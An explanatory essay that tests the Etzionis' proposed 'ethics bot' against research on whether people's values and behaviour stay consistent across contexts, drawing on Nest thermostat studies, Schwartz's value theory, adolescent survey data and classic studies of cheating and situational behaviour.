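# Do people bring the same values to their devices, and can one person's values be read from behaviour?

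## The argument for letting devices learn their owner's values

An ethics bot is a proposed computer program that would infer a person's moral preferences from their behaviour and instruct their devices to act accordingly. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, introduced the idea in 2016. Their standard example is a person who buys recycled paper, drives a Prius hybrid, donates to the Sierra Club (an American environmental organisation), prefers local food and never buys Styrofoam cups. The program would infer that this person highly values protecting the environment. It would then instruct the person's driverless car to refuel only with environmentally friendly gas, switch on the air conditioning only when the temperature is high, and turn off the engine at stops (Etzioni and Etzioni 2017, *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*).

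Most of the evidence in this example comes from shopping and giving, while the instructions concern driving. Applying that evidence to driving is sound only if people bring the same values to different parts of their lives and someone can read those values from a record of behaviour.

The bot would draw on thousands of items of information, some public and some from the person's own computers and other devices. The Etzionis compare it to the software that companies use to infer what consumers want and target advertising at them, except that the bot would serve the person it studies. It would extract particular preferences and apply them, rather than give the car a moral philosophy to reason with. The owner could override any instruction, and the bot would update its profile at regular intervals. The Etzionis also imagined other uses. Someone who learns from the bot that they gave less to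 charity over ten years than they had thought could tell their banking app to give more. A driver who knows they are quick to anger could have the bot mute the horn in advance. In 2017 the Etzionis still called all this a research agenda.

### The alternatives

A manufacturer could instead ask the community what its cars should do. The Etzionis object that a person belongs to several communities with different values, and that people who agree on a general principle often disagree on the details a programmer needs. Many people agree that the environment deserves protection but disagree about how much a car may emit or whether it should idle at a stop sign. The Etzionis also distrust polls, because answers shift with the wording and order of the questions, where people answer and who is asking, and because the same people answer the same question rather differently the second time. This last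 objection is also a problem for their own proposal, because people's behaviour may be unsteady too, and the Etzionis offer no evidence that it is steadier than their moral opinions.

Owners could also set each device themselves, but they would have many choices to make. Tesla, for instance, lets them choose the distance their car keeps from the one in front. Facebook users complained about the complexity of five main privacy settings, and a person with a car, a thermostat, a refrigerator and a banking app would face a menu for each. Etzioni and Etzioni point to studies of retirement saving, organ donation and consumer technology in which most people kept the default, even when there were only two options. People who do make the effort tend to look at a few features and ignore the rest, a limit that software doesn't share. A donor, for example, might check a charity's purpose and reputation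 but never look at its ratio of expenses to payouts.

Programmers could teach machines ethics by building in a moral theory, but every well-known theory sometimes gives results that most people reject. A strict ban on lying would oblige someone to tell a murderer where his victim is, and a car that minimised total damage might crash into the cheaper of two cars. A car could instead learn by observing human drivers, but serious crashes are so rare that it would have to follow one driver for several lifetimes to see enough of them. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Pooling the records of millions of drivers would supply enough cases, but the car would then learn whatever is common, including speeding and tailgating.

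An ethics bot also learns from what people do, and the Etzionis answer the same objection to it by separating law from personal choice. Legislatures and courts have already decided that a car must stop at a stop sign, so the car and its owner have nothing to decide. The law does not cover whether to pick up a hitchhiker, help a stranded motorist, buy the cleaner fuel or lend the car to a friend. The bot would handle only choices like these. The Etzionis think society has judged such choices not to be significantly harmful, and they also give this reply to the worry that an owner's conduct may be bad. Some decisions involve both law and personal choice. For example, the law requires cars to yield to pedestrians in many situations, and the bot would decide whether to go right up to the legal limit or leave a wide margin, depending on how much respect for others the owner shows. In very rare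 cases that neither the law nor the bot covers, such as a choice between two unavoidable collisions, the Etzionis would let the car choose at random and have no-fault insurance compensate the injured.

### One profile for every device

The proposal is attractive because a person would need only one bot. The Etzionis argue that "people bring their same basic values to different pursuits", so a single analysis can guide shopping, driving and volunteering. They give the example of a person whose record shows only self-interest. The bot would send this person's shopping software to the sellers with the lowest prices and best quality, regardless of how those sellers treat their workers, and would let the financial software give to charity only when the tax deduction or the goodwill covered the cost. The practical gain is largest for a new device. A driverless car has no history with its owner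 on its first day, but it could use a profile from elsewhere. The Etzionis state as fact that values carry over between pursuits and cite no study for it.

They offer the Nest thermostat as proof that simple ethics bots already exist. It went on sale in 2011, and more than a million people had used it by 2017. The thermostat records the temperatures a household sets for about a week, builds a schedule from them, and uses a motion sensor to cut heating and cooling when nobody is home. It meets the definition of an ethics bot because it assesses people's preferences and applies them to a machine.

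The Etzionis also report that many people rejected the thermostat's choice when it was within two degrees of the temperature they preferred, on the side that saved energy. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes a similar reaction in trials before the launch. Users were unhappy when the designers, assuming they wanted to save energy, turned the heating down to a temperature they had never set. Others who started with a ready-made schedule over-adjusted it and wasted more energy than if they had started with none. Nest's vice president of technology, Yoky Matsuoka, described the same reaction at a conference that MIT Technology Review's *EmTech* (2014) covered. The company concluded that its software should never choose a temperature the customer had not selected.

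Nest continued some nudging. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that gradually shifts a household's schedule over several weeks and lets users change it back at any time. SoCalGas' *Advice No. 5028-A* (2016), a filing by a Californian gas utility, gives an average reduction in heating of 3.5% over one winter, measured against a control group in neighbouring states. Some owners evidently left the changes in place, so users in the early trials were probably objecting more to sudden, unexplained changes than to saving energy.

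Nest is weak support for the larger proposal, though. It learns temperature preferences from a temperature dial and uses them only to set the temperature, so nothing carries over from one pursuit to another. The preference is also probably not a moral one for most users. *Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025), a review of the psychology of likes and dislikes, uses the air conditioner as its example of an object that people judge mainly by its usefulness and only a little as an expression of their values.

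### Five premises

The Etzionis do not lay out their argument step by step. It needs at least these premises:

1. A person's basic values are the same across pursuits.
2. Those values last long enough for past behaviour to guide later decisions.
3. Behaviour expresses them, and does so better than words.
4. An observer can work back from the behaviour to the values.
5. People want their devices to act on those values.

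Suppose someone cares about the environment in the supermarket but hardly at all on the motorway. Premise 1 is then false of that person, and a profile based on their shopping will result in the wrong instructions for their car. A bot could still be useful within one domain, as Nest is, but every device would need its own history instead of sharing a single profile.

If values change quickly (premise 2), the bot will act on values its owner no longer holds. Regular updating deals with slow change, but it helps less with sudden change, such as after a religious conversion or the birth of a child. The bot needs to observe many actions to form a profile, and the old actions will outnumber the new ones for a long time.

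Premise 3 includes a comparison between behaviour and what people say in questionnaires and interviews. The Etzionis give the example of a person who claims to attend church regularly but is recorded playing golf during services. They add that reported attitudes correlate poorly with behaviour. But the golfer may not care much about religion, or may care and fail to act on it, in which case their words are the better guide to their values. The driver who has the bot mute the horn in advance is an example of the second case, since a bot that relied only on past behaviour would conclude that this driver likes using the horn. If behaviour mostly reflects income, habit and what shops have in stock, then premise 3 fails and a questionnaire would be cheaper and less intrusive.

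Values could also shape behaviour without being recoverable from it, which is the concern of premise 4. Someone may buy a Prius to save money on fuel, for example. Yang and Newman (2013) found this problem when they interviewed 23 Nest users in 19 households for *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*. One man had turned the temperature down for a visiting daughter, who was pregnant and disliked the heat. The thermostat added the cooler setting to its schedule as if the family wanted it every day. Its data were accurate but did not include his reason for the change, so it made the wrong inference. Another participant programmed the schedule by hand to stop the thermostat learning from the rest of his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low. Nine participants, many of whom had regular routines, said the device remembered their settings well enough, while eight said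 the learning did not work well.

Premise 5 can fail even when the other four hold. Many of the people Yang and Newman interviewed had bought the thermostat partly to save energy, yet several said they put comfort first. A device that acted on the value behind the purchase might still regularly annoy its owner. The override button limits this problem, but using it gives the owner back some of the work the bot was meant to remove.

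Each premise can be partly true. The Etzionis themselves say that even a weak ethics bot would be better than leaving devices without moral guidance. So it mainly matters how far each premise holds, and judging that requires careful wording and a way to interpret the numbers that researchers report.

### Values, attitudes, preferences and correlations

A basic value is a broad goal, such as caring for others or being independent, that a person ranks against other goals and uses to judge actions in many settings. Most psychologists treat this breadth as part of the definition. Schwartz (2022), whose theory dominates the field, writes that values transcend specific actions and situations. An attitude is a narrower evaluation, favourable or unfavourable, of a particular thing such as a politician, a brand or a policy. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe a path from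 values through attitudes to actions. In one study, people's openness to change predicted their attitude to hunting, which in turn predicted how often they said they hunted. Hanel and colleagues knew of no study that had traced the whole path using observed behaviour instead of self-reports.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Preferences depend on values but also on beliefs, costs and circumstances. For example, whether someone would rather have a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm or build a shelter. A moral preference is a preference about options that affect other people or raise questions of right and wrong. Behaviour is what the person does. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone,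 which would remove the distinction between preference and behaviour, but most economists have continued to treat preference as a state of mind.

A person's values, attitudes, preferences and behaviour can differ. Someone may value nature and have a favourable attitude to electric cars, but prefer and drive a particular petrol car because they have nowhere to charge the electric one on offer. A program that recorded only the driving would miss most of this.

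Researchers usually report how well one of these things predicts another as a correlation, written r, which runs from -1 to 1. Suppose they score 1,000 people on how green their shopping is and how green their driving is. They first convert each score into a distance from the group's average, in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), and call the results z₁ and z₂. Then

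r = the average of z₁ × z₂ over all 1,000 people.

If people who are above average on one score tend to be above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is r. If the two scores have no linear relation, the products cancel out and r is 0.

If r = 0.2 and both scores follow the usual bell curve, a shopper who is greener than 84% of the group is expected to be greener than about 58% of it as a driver. If two people are picked at random, the greener shopper is also the greener driver about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With r = 0.5, the same shopper's expected rank as a driver rises to about 69%, and the greener shopper is the greener driver in two pairs out of three. But knowing how someone shops reduces the typical error in guessing how they drive by only 2% when r = 0.2 and 13% when r = 0.5.

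CEBMa's *Effect Sizes* lists the statistician Jacob Cohen's rules of thumb, which class a correlation of 0.1 as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. Many authors also square r to get the share of variance explained, which would be 4% and 25% here. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call this practice misleading. They prefer to look at concrete consequences, and they note that even r = 0.05, though very small for explaining a single event, can matter before long as events add up. This is relevant to a device that makes thousands of small decisions. However, the gain is an average over many owners. If the device has misread one owner, its mistakes will probably all point the same way, and more decisions will not cancel them out.

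Also, r measures only people's positions relative to one another. If everyone is much less green when driving than when shopping, but their order from greenest to least green stays the same, r can still be 1. A car that acted directly on its owner's shopping profile would then be too green for all of them.

The size of a correlation also depends on what researchers choose to correlate. Tormala and Rucker describe a 1974 study in which Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen measured people's attitudes to being religious along with 100 religious behaviours, such as praying before meals and giving money to religious institutions. The attitudes predicted single behaviours poorly but the total of all 100 very well. An ethics bot could use many acts to estimate what its owner cares about, but it would then have to use that estimate to decide one act at a time, such as whether to stop for a hitchhiker.

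## What a basic value is, and what counts as having the same one in two contexts

Premise 1 of the Etzionis' argument, the carry-over claim, is that a person brings the same basic values to different pursuits. To test it, researchers need a list of values and a way to measure how much each one matters to a person. Most take both from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

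### Schwartz's ten values

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz says that people everywhere have to meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another, and keep their groups going. He derives ten values from these three requirements and defines each by the goal it expresses.

| Value | Goal | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and choose for oneself | Openness to change |
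| Stimulation | To have novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | To enjoy oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | To succeed by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | To control people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | To keep oneself and society safe and stable | Conservation |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation |
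| Tradition | To keep the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | To look after the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | To protect all people and nature | Self-transcendence |

The values form a circle in this order, with universalism next to self-direction. One action can often serve two neighbouring values. Seeking a promotion, for instance, can serve the desire for both success and control over others. Pursuing one value usually gets in the way of pursuing those on the opposite side. Schwartz sums up the circle in two dimensions: openness to change versus conservation (preserving order), and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence (concern for others).

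Good evidence supports the circle. Researchers correlate people's ratings of the values and draw a map on which highly correlated values lie close together. Schwartz reports the expected arrangement in samples from 67 countries. Colleagues in 18 countries also added values they thought he had missed, but none turned out to be an eleventh basic value.

The number ten is less firm, since Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many values as they find useful. A later version has 19 values and treats protecting nature, tolerance, and concern for equality and justice as separate values. How researchers divide the circle affects who counts as consistent. Someone who is generous to their family but indifferent to a stranded motorist seems inconsistent if "caring for others"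 is one value. In Schwartz's scheme, this person may rank benevolence high and universalism low both at home and on the road.

### How questionnaires measure priorities

Schwartz's original questionnaire lists 57 short phrases, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)", and people rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their life. His later questionnaires describe imaginary people, and respondents rate how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey, which interviews people in about 30 countries every two years, long used a version with 21 of these portraits, including one of a person who cares about looking after the environment.

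Some people give high ratings to everything. GESIS, a German social science institute, therefore recommends centring the scores, which means subtracting each person's own average:

priority of a value = average rating of that value's items − average rating of all items.

Suppose two people both rate universalism 5 out of 6, but one averages 4 over the whole questionnaire and the other averages 5.3. Their centred scores (the rating minus the person's average) are +1 and −0.3, so the first person puts universalism above most other values and the second puts it slightly below. Schwartz cares about this relative score because most actions serve some values at the expense of others.

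Centring also discards a person's average rating, which Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue can be meaningful. Someone who rates every value low may care little about guiding principles, while someone who rates every value high may live by them, yet the two can have identical centred profiles. A car that used these profiles to decide how much of its owner's money to spend on cleaner fuel would treat them alike, although one may be far more willing to pay.

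Short questionnaires are also imprecise. The 21-portrait version has only two portraits for most values, and Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.57. A reliability of 1 would mean that all the items for a value rank people in the same order. Random error weakens correlations, so researchers who use short scales will find less consistency between contexts than there is.

### Definition or finding?

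Schwartz holds that a value, by definition, applies across situations. So do the sociologist Talcott Parsons and the psychologist Milton Rokeach, whom Steinert also discusses. The claim that people bring the same values to their devices can therefore seem true without any evidence.

But a goal can apply in many situations without being equally important in all of them. An encyclopedia entry, *Values Theory and Research*, repeats Schwartz's example of obedience, which is relevant at work, at school, in sport and in the family. An employee may understand what obeying her football coach would involve and still care about obedience only at work.

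A stricter definition would not help. If psychologists called something a basic value only when a person ranked it equally high everywhere, a shopper who cared about the environment while shopping but forgot about it on the motorway would not hold environmental protection as a basic value. Nobody would know how many people held any basic values at all, because the definition doesn't show how often people's rankings stay the same.

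The standard questionnaires can't show whether a person has the same values in different contexts, because Schwartz deliberately left context out of them, in keeping with his definition of a value. Respondents answer for their life as a whole, so researchers can't tell whether they would have answered differently about home and work. Schwartz accepts that people's priorities in particular situations may vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can measure this by rewording the instructions. The claim that people carry their values from one context to another then becomes a claim about how much their priorities vary.

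### Three kinds of consistency

Researchers who ask about each context separately can look for three kinds of consistency. Rank-order consistency means people keep their positions relative to one another. Mean-level consistency means the group's average stays the same. Within-person consistency means one person's ordering of values stays the same. Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012), in *One and Not the Same*, point out that none of these depends on the others. In an invented example, three people rate out of 10 how much they care about the environment and about saving time, first as shoppers and then as drivers.

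| | Environment, shopping | Environment, driving | Saving time, shopping | Saving time, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Cleo | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

For the environment, rank-order consistency is perfect (r = 1), since Ana comes first and Cleo last in both contexts. Mean-level consistency fails, because the average drops from 8 to 5. For saving time, the average stays at 6, but the order of the three people reverses (r = −1). Only Cleo shows within-person consistency, because she puts time ahead of the environment in both contexts. Ana and Ben put the environment first as shoppers and time first as drivers.

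A car has to choose between things its owner wants, such as arriving early and burning less fuel. It therefore needs Ana's ranking of her values when she drives. If it used the ranking inferred from her shopping, it would save fuel when she would rather save time.

Rank-order consistency can still be useful, but only to someone who has data on other people. A manufacturer that knew how shoppers and drivers score in general could predict Ana's score as a driver:

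driving score = driving average + r × (shopping score − shopping average) × (spread of driving scores ÷ spread of shopping scores).

The driving scores here are twice as spread out as the shopping scores, so the prediction for Ana's concern for the environment is 5 + 1 × (9 − 8) × 2 = 7, which is correct. An ethics bot that read only its owner's records could not make this calculation. If r were 0.5 instead of 1, the prediction would be 6, because a lower r moves the prediction closer to the average driver's score of 5.

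### Pupils at home, at school and as citizens

Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo believed theirs was the first study of rank-order consistency in values across contexts. They surveyed pupils in grades 5–6 and 10–11 in Israel and Germany. The pupils rated twelve items, three each for achievement, benevolence, conformity and self-direction. They rated each item once as family members, once as students and once as Israelis or Germans. A typical item was "as a student, it is important to me to be creative". Each context had its own page, and the researchers varied the order of the pages and centred the ratings within each context.

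Among the 2,008 pupils from the majority populations, scores for the same value in two contexts correlated at 0.42 on average in Israel and 0.52 in Germany. If scores follow a bell curve, an Israeli pupil who ranks above 84% of the group on a value in one context should rank above about 66% of it in another, and a German pupil above about 70%. The lowest correlation was 0.21, between benevolence at home and at school among Israeli pupils. Benevolence is the closest of the four values to what an ethics bot would look for. These pupils' wish to be helpful, honest and forgiving at home only weakly predicted the same wish at school.

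One way to interpret such correlations is to think of each score as the sum of a part that the pupil carries everywhere and an unrelated part that belongs to the context, including random error. If both parts vary equally from pupil to pupil in every context, then

r = variance of the carried part ÷ (variance of the carried part + variance of the context part).

In this simple model, the part that carries over between contexts accounts for a little under half of the differences between Israeli pupils and a little over half of those between German pupils.

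The rest may be mostly random error. In a pilot study, 48 adolescents filled in the questionnaire twice, 24 days apart, and their two answers about the same value in the same context correlated at only 0.49. Daniel and colleagues conclude that context matters, because the pupils in the main study rated all the contexts in one sitting, could remember their earlier answers, and still answered differently. But with a retest correlation this low, the questionnaire probably could not have detected much more consistency than it did. A standard correction for random error divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. With the study's average reliability of 0.65, this raises the Israeli correlation to about 0.65 and the German one to 0.80. These corrected figures are probably too high, because the same twelve items came up in every context, and a pupil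 with an unusual idea of what "creative" means would have looked consistent for that reason alone.

Average ratings did change between contexts. *Value Differentiation in Adolescence* (Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues, 2012) analysed 3,497 pupils from four cultural groups. In all four, pupils gave achievement the most weight as students and the least as family members, and did the opposite with benevolence. Each pupil's own ratings of a value also varied across the three contexts, with a typical spread close to that of the ratings 3, 4 and 5 on a six-point scale. Part of this spread is the shift that everyone makes between home and school, and part is error.

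Some of the variation between contexts is probably real and specific to the person, though. Daniel, Boehnke and Knafo-Noam (2016), in *Value-differentiation and self-esteem among majority and immigrant youth*, found lower self-esteem among Israeli adolescents whose values varied more between contexts. Chance alone would not produce such a link, but it could also arise if adolescents with low self-esteem answer questionnaires more erratically.

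### When the order reverses

*One and Not the Same* also covers 2,016 pupils from minorities: immigrants from the former Soviet Union in both countries, Arab citizens of Israel, and Turkish immigrants in Germany. Some of the pupils counted as immigrants were born in the country to immigrant parents. Their correlations across family, school and country were positive, from 0.14 to 0.63, and much like those of the majority. These pupils also rated the values as members of their ethnic group, and those results were very different in the two countries. The table gives the range of correlations between each value in the ethnic context and the same value in the other three.

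| Value | Both minorities in Israel | Ex-Soviet immigrants in Germany | Turkish immigrants in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.33 to 0.48 | −0.41 to −0.25 | −0.37 to −0.32 |
| Conformity | 0.24 to 0.48 | −0.31 to −0.23 | −0.34 to −0.32 |
| Achievement | 0.25 to 0.41 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Benevolence | 0.19 to 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.11 | −0.06 to 0.02 |

In Germany, minority pupils who cared more than others about independence at home, at school and as Germans tended to care less about it as Turks or Russians. Daniel and colleagues suggest that these pupils see conforming to their ethnic culture as a way of being independent of German society. They also mention that German culture may differ more from Turkish and Russian culture than Israeli culture does from Russian and Arab culture, and that Israel has pressed immigrants harder to assimilate. The questionnaire's language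 probably doesn't explain the difference between the countries, because most ex-Soviet pupils in both answered in the majority's language and their results still differed.

The German result could also be a clerical error. On the researchers' map, self-direction in the ethnic context lies where conformity lies in the other contexts, and vice versa. Swapping the two sets of items on one page of the German questionnaire, or in the data file, would have produced the same reversal, and Daniel and colleagues do not mention checking for this. A swap would not explain why benevolence correlated near zero, but such a surprising result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If the result is right, using a profile from one part of these pupils' lives in another would be worse than having no profile, because it would predict the wrong priorities.

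### How far the results apply to devices

All these figures come from adolescents' self-reports. A pupil who calls ambition important "as a student" may be describing what schools expect of students in general. Pupils may also have tried to appear consistent from one page to the next. Daniel and colleagues reply that the results were similar in other samples, where each participant rated just one randomly chosen context. Those results support the differences in averages but can't support the correlations, which require two ratings from the same person.

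Adults might be more or less consistent than adolescents. Adolescents are still working out who they are, which could make their values unusually dependent on the company they are in. But the older pupils' values varied slightly more between contexts than the younger ones', and Daniel and colleagues expect the variation to keep increasing into early adulthood as people take on more roles.

The contexts also differ from those that matter to an ethics bot. Family member, student and citizen are social roles, and each comes with other people's expectations. Shopping and driving are activities, and someone may do both in the same role, such as parent, so values could carry over better between them than between roles. They could also carry over less well, since a driver in a hurry has different things to think about than a shopper with time to read labels.

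### One value system or several

In 1996, the psychologists Clive Seligman and Albert Katz argued that a person has several value systems, each tied to a context, rather than a single ordering of values. They found that people's value priorities changed with the political issue they were thinking about when asked. Heath (2004), in a dissertation on environmental conflict, describes the same idea as a dynamic hierarchy of values that changes with the situation. If this is right, we can't say how much Ana values the environment without specifying what she is doing.

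People could develop separate value systems because those around them disagree. A school may prize achievement while a pupil's friends find it unsociable. According to *Value Differentiation in Adolescence*, the pupil can adopt one side's values everywhere, merge the two sets, or keep both and use each in its own context. Immigrant pupils face more of these disagreements, and their values varied more between contexts than other pupils' values did, but the difference was small (0.15 standard deviations in Israel and 0.11 in Germany).

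Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo reply to Seligman and Katz that the importance a person gives a value shifts between contexts, while the person's standing relative to others persists. A boy may care less about politeness with his friends than with his parents and still be more polite than most boys in both settings. This is a good reason to keep treating values as lasting personal characteristics, but it doesn't refute Seligman and Katz, because they were writing about how one person orders their values and the correlations are about people's positions in a group. Ana, in the invented table, fits both accounts on the environment.

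A manufacturer can correct for a shift that all drivers share by lowering every profile by the same amount, but it cannot correct for shifts specific to one owner. Correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 are low enough that there could be many such shifts, even after a generous allowance for error.

### Values at work

Research on work values gives some evidence about adults. Schneider, Kern and Lorenz (2025), in *Unifying work values*, define work values as the form basic values take at work. Self-direction, for example, becomes the freedom to decide how to do one's job. They accept that a value can matter more in one of a person's roles than in another.

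Schneider, Striebing and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing circularity*, measured basic values and work values in 853 German employees, whose average age was about 44. The eleven work values formed much the same circle as the basic ones, so people seem to understand the values in the same way at work as elsewhere, though they may not give them the same weight. Correlations between each work value and the broad side of the circle it belongs to ranged from 0.16 (safety at work with conservation) to 0.57 (authority at work with self-enhancement), with an average of about 0.32.

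These figures probably understate the consistency, because each compares something narrow with something broad. Conservation includes tradition and obedience as well as safety, and an employee may want a safe workplace without caring about the other two. Employees who were more worried about the environment in general also gave more weight to protecting it at work, with a correlation of 0.52. That comparison is closer to the Etzionis' example of the green shopper. However, the general questions were about beliefs, such as whether an ecological catastrophe is coming, and the researchers did not centre the scores.

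The same employees also rated how well their values matched their employer's. Schneider, Striebing and colleagues predicted these ratings better when they added work values to general values. A device maker might likewise learn more from a few questions about driving than from a long profile of general values.

### The same value in different acts

Even when a value has the same weight in two contexts, it does not determine what a person will want done. In *Human values and value instantiations*, Hanel (2016) studied instantiations, the concrete examples that people connect with abstract values. He found some differences between Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, but larger differences between people within each country. People associated creativity with art and not with science, particularly in the UK and not in Brazil, although a follow-up suggested that this may depend on how researchers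 present art and science.

Two owners may therefore both put nature first and mean different things by it. One buys organic food and flies to Thailand every winter, while the other eats what is cheapest and has sold the car. The Etzionis object to community rules because agreement on a principle leaves the details open, and this objection applies to personal profiles too. Ana's shopping can show that she chooses recycled paper and local vegetables, but not whether she considers an engine idling at a red light an environmental matter.

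## Whether people act consistently from one situation to another

An ethics bot would learn from what people do, so the carry-over claim also needs evidence about behaviour. Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied whether someone who behaves honestly or kindly in one situation also does so in others. They have mostly found that a single act poorly predicts the next, but they disagree about what follows from this.

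### Children with a chance to cheat

The American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the first large study of this kind, *Studies in Deceit*, in 1928. They gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal with little apparent risk of being caught, and secretly recorded what each child did. In one test, they collected and copied pupils' answers, returned the papers with an answer key, asked the pupils to mark their own work, and counted the changed answers. In other tests, children could peep during a game they were meant to play with closed eyes, exaggerate their results in an athletic contest, or pocket coins that came with a puzzle.

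Hartshorne and May found that how much children cheated on one test only weakly predicted how much they cheated on another, with an average correlation of a little over 0.2. The correlation was higher when two tests offered the same way of cheating in the same setting. They concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations rather than a single trait.

Cheating also depended on opportunity. Time, the American news magazine, reported a talk in which May described tests on 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. When teachers watched so closely that cheating was almost impossible, 3% of the pupils still cheated. More cheated when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

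Theodore Newcomb found even less consistency in a 1929 study of 51 boys at a summer camp. He collected daily records of how outgoing each boy was in 21 situations, such as how much he talked at meals and how much of the time he played alone. The average correlation between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another was about 0.14. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recalls that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave personality research for social psychology.

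Walter Mischel had himself generalized from such findings in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), where he reviewed decades of research and concluded that people's rank on almost any trait changes considerably from one kind of situation to another. This challenged psychologists' assumption that a conscientious person would be more conscientious than others nearly everywhere. Mischel thought the assumption had led them to look for consistency in the wrong place. Many colleagues took him to mean that personality hardly matters. He later complained that they had misread him, since he had never denied that people differ in lasting ways.

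### Averages are steadier than single acts

Seymour Epstein gave the best-known reply in 1979. He argued that a single act, like a single exam question, depends too much on chance to reveal much about the person. He showed that people look far more consistent in many kinds of behaviour and feeling when researchers average over many occasions.

A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910 gives the size of this effect. Like the simple model of the pupils' values, it treats each act as a general part plus a part peculiar to the occasion. If two single acts correlate at r, these parts account for shares r and 1 − r of the differences between people. Averaging k acts keeps the general part but shrinks the occasional part to (1 − r)/k, because the peculiarities of different occasions tend to cancel out. One average of k acts therefore correlates with another average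 of k acts at

r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.2, close to Hartshorne and May's figure, and k = 25, this gives 5 ÷ 5.8, or about 0.86. A child who is more honest than 84% of the group over 25 tests should be more honest than about 81% over another 25. So the low correlations between single tests are compatible with large and lasting differences in children's overall honesty.

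But a device often has to decide one case at a time, and the next case has its own peculiarities that no averaging of past cases can remove. The average of k acts correlates with one new act at

r ÷ √(r + (1 − r)/k),

which is only about 0.42 for the same 25 acts.

| Number of past acts (k) | Correlation with the average of k new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
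| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The values in the last column can never exceed the square root of r, which is 0.447 here, no matter how long the record is. With a record of 25 acts, a bot already has most of the accuracy it can ever reach in predicting a single decision, yet its typical error is only about 9% smaller than if it assumed its owner was average.

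How much it matters whether people act consistently depends on the decision. If a banking app has to set a yearly budget for charity, it needs an estimate of its owner's general generosity, and errors about individual donations may cancel out. But a car that decides whether to stop for a particular stranded motorist needs to predict what its owner would want in that situation.

The calculation also assumes that all the acts are equally related to one another, which probably makes the bot's predictions look better than they would be. Suppose instead that two shopping acts correlate at 0.4, but a shopping act and a driving act correlate at only 0.1. The average of 25 shopping acts then correlates at 0.94 with the average of another 25, so the bot's estimate of its owner would look very reliable. But that average would correlate with a single driving act at only 0.15. A million more purchases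 would raise this to just 0.16, because they would improve the estimate of how the owner shops without making shopping more closely related to driving.

Epstein's reply has the same weakness. His evidence came largely from averaging behaviour over days, and people may behave consistently from day to day because they keep returning to the same situations. Someone who behaves the same way every Monday at the office may behave quite differently at home.

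### If-then patterns

Averaging a person's behaviour also discards any pattern in how it varies between situations. Mischel gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to people who have power over him, while the other does the reverse. Because their average scores are identical, an employee couldn't use them to work out which of the two would be an aggressive boss.

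Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare a person's average behaviour to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but meteorologists who studied only such averages would learn little about what causes the weather to change. They propose describing a person by a set of if-then patterns instead: if a situation has a certain feature, this person tends to act in a certain way.

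The main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded what the child did in five situations:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened them;
- another child approached them in a friendly way;
- an adult praised them;
- an adult warned them;
- an adult punished them by keeping them out of the group's activity for a while.

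The researchers first compared each child with the camp's average in each situation. This removed the differences between situations that all the children shared, such as being angrier when teased than when praised. They then split each child's record into two sets of occasions and correlated the child's pattern across the five situations in one set with the pattern in the other. If the remaining variation had been random, the correlations would have averaged zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk.

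Some children had distinctive patterns. One was much more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. This child's two patterns correlated at 0.89. Another child was most aggressive when a peer approached in a friendly way and not especially aggressive after a warning, though this pattern was less stable (0.49).

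These results are good evidence that some of the variation between situations is characteristic of the person. They are weaker evidence that a device could predict kindness, because prosocial talk had the least stable pattern of the four. The children came to the camp because of problems such as aggression, so their patterns of aggression may be unusually pronounced.

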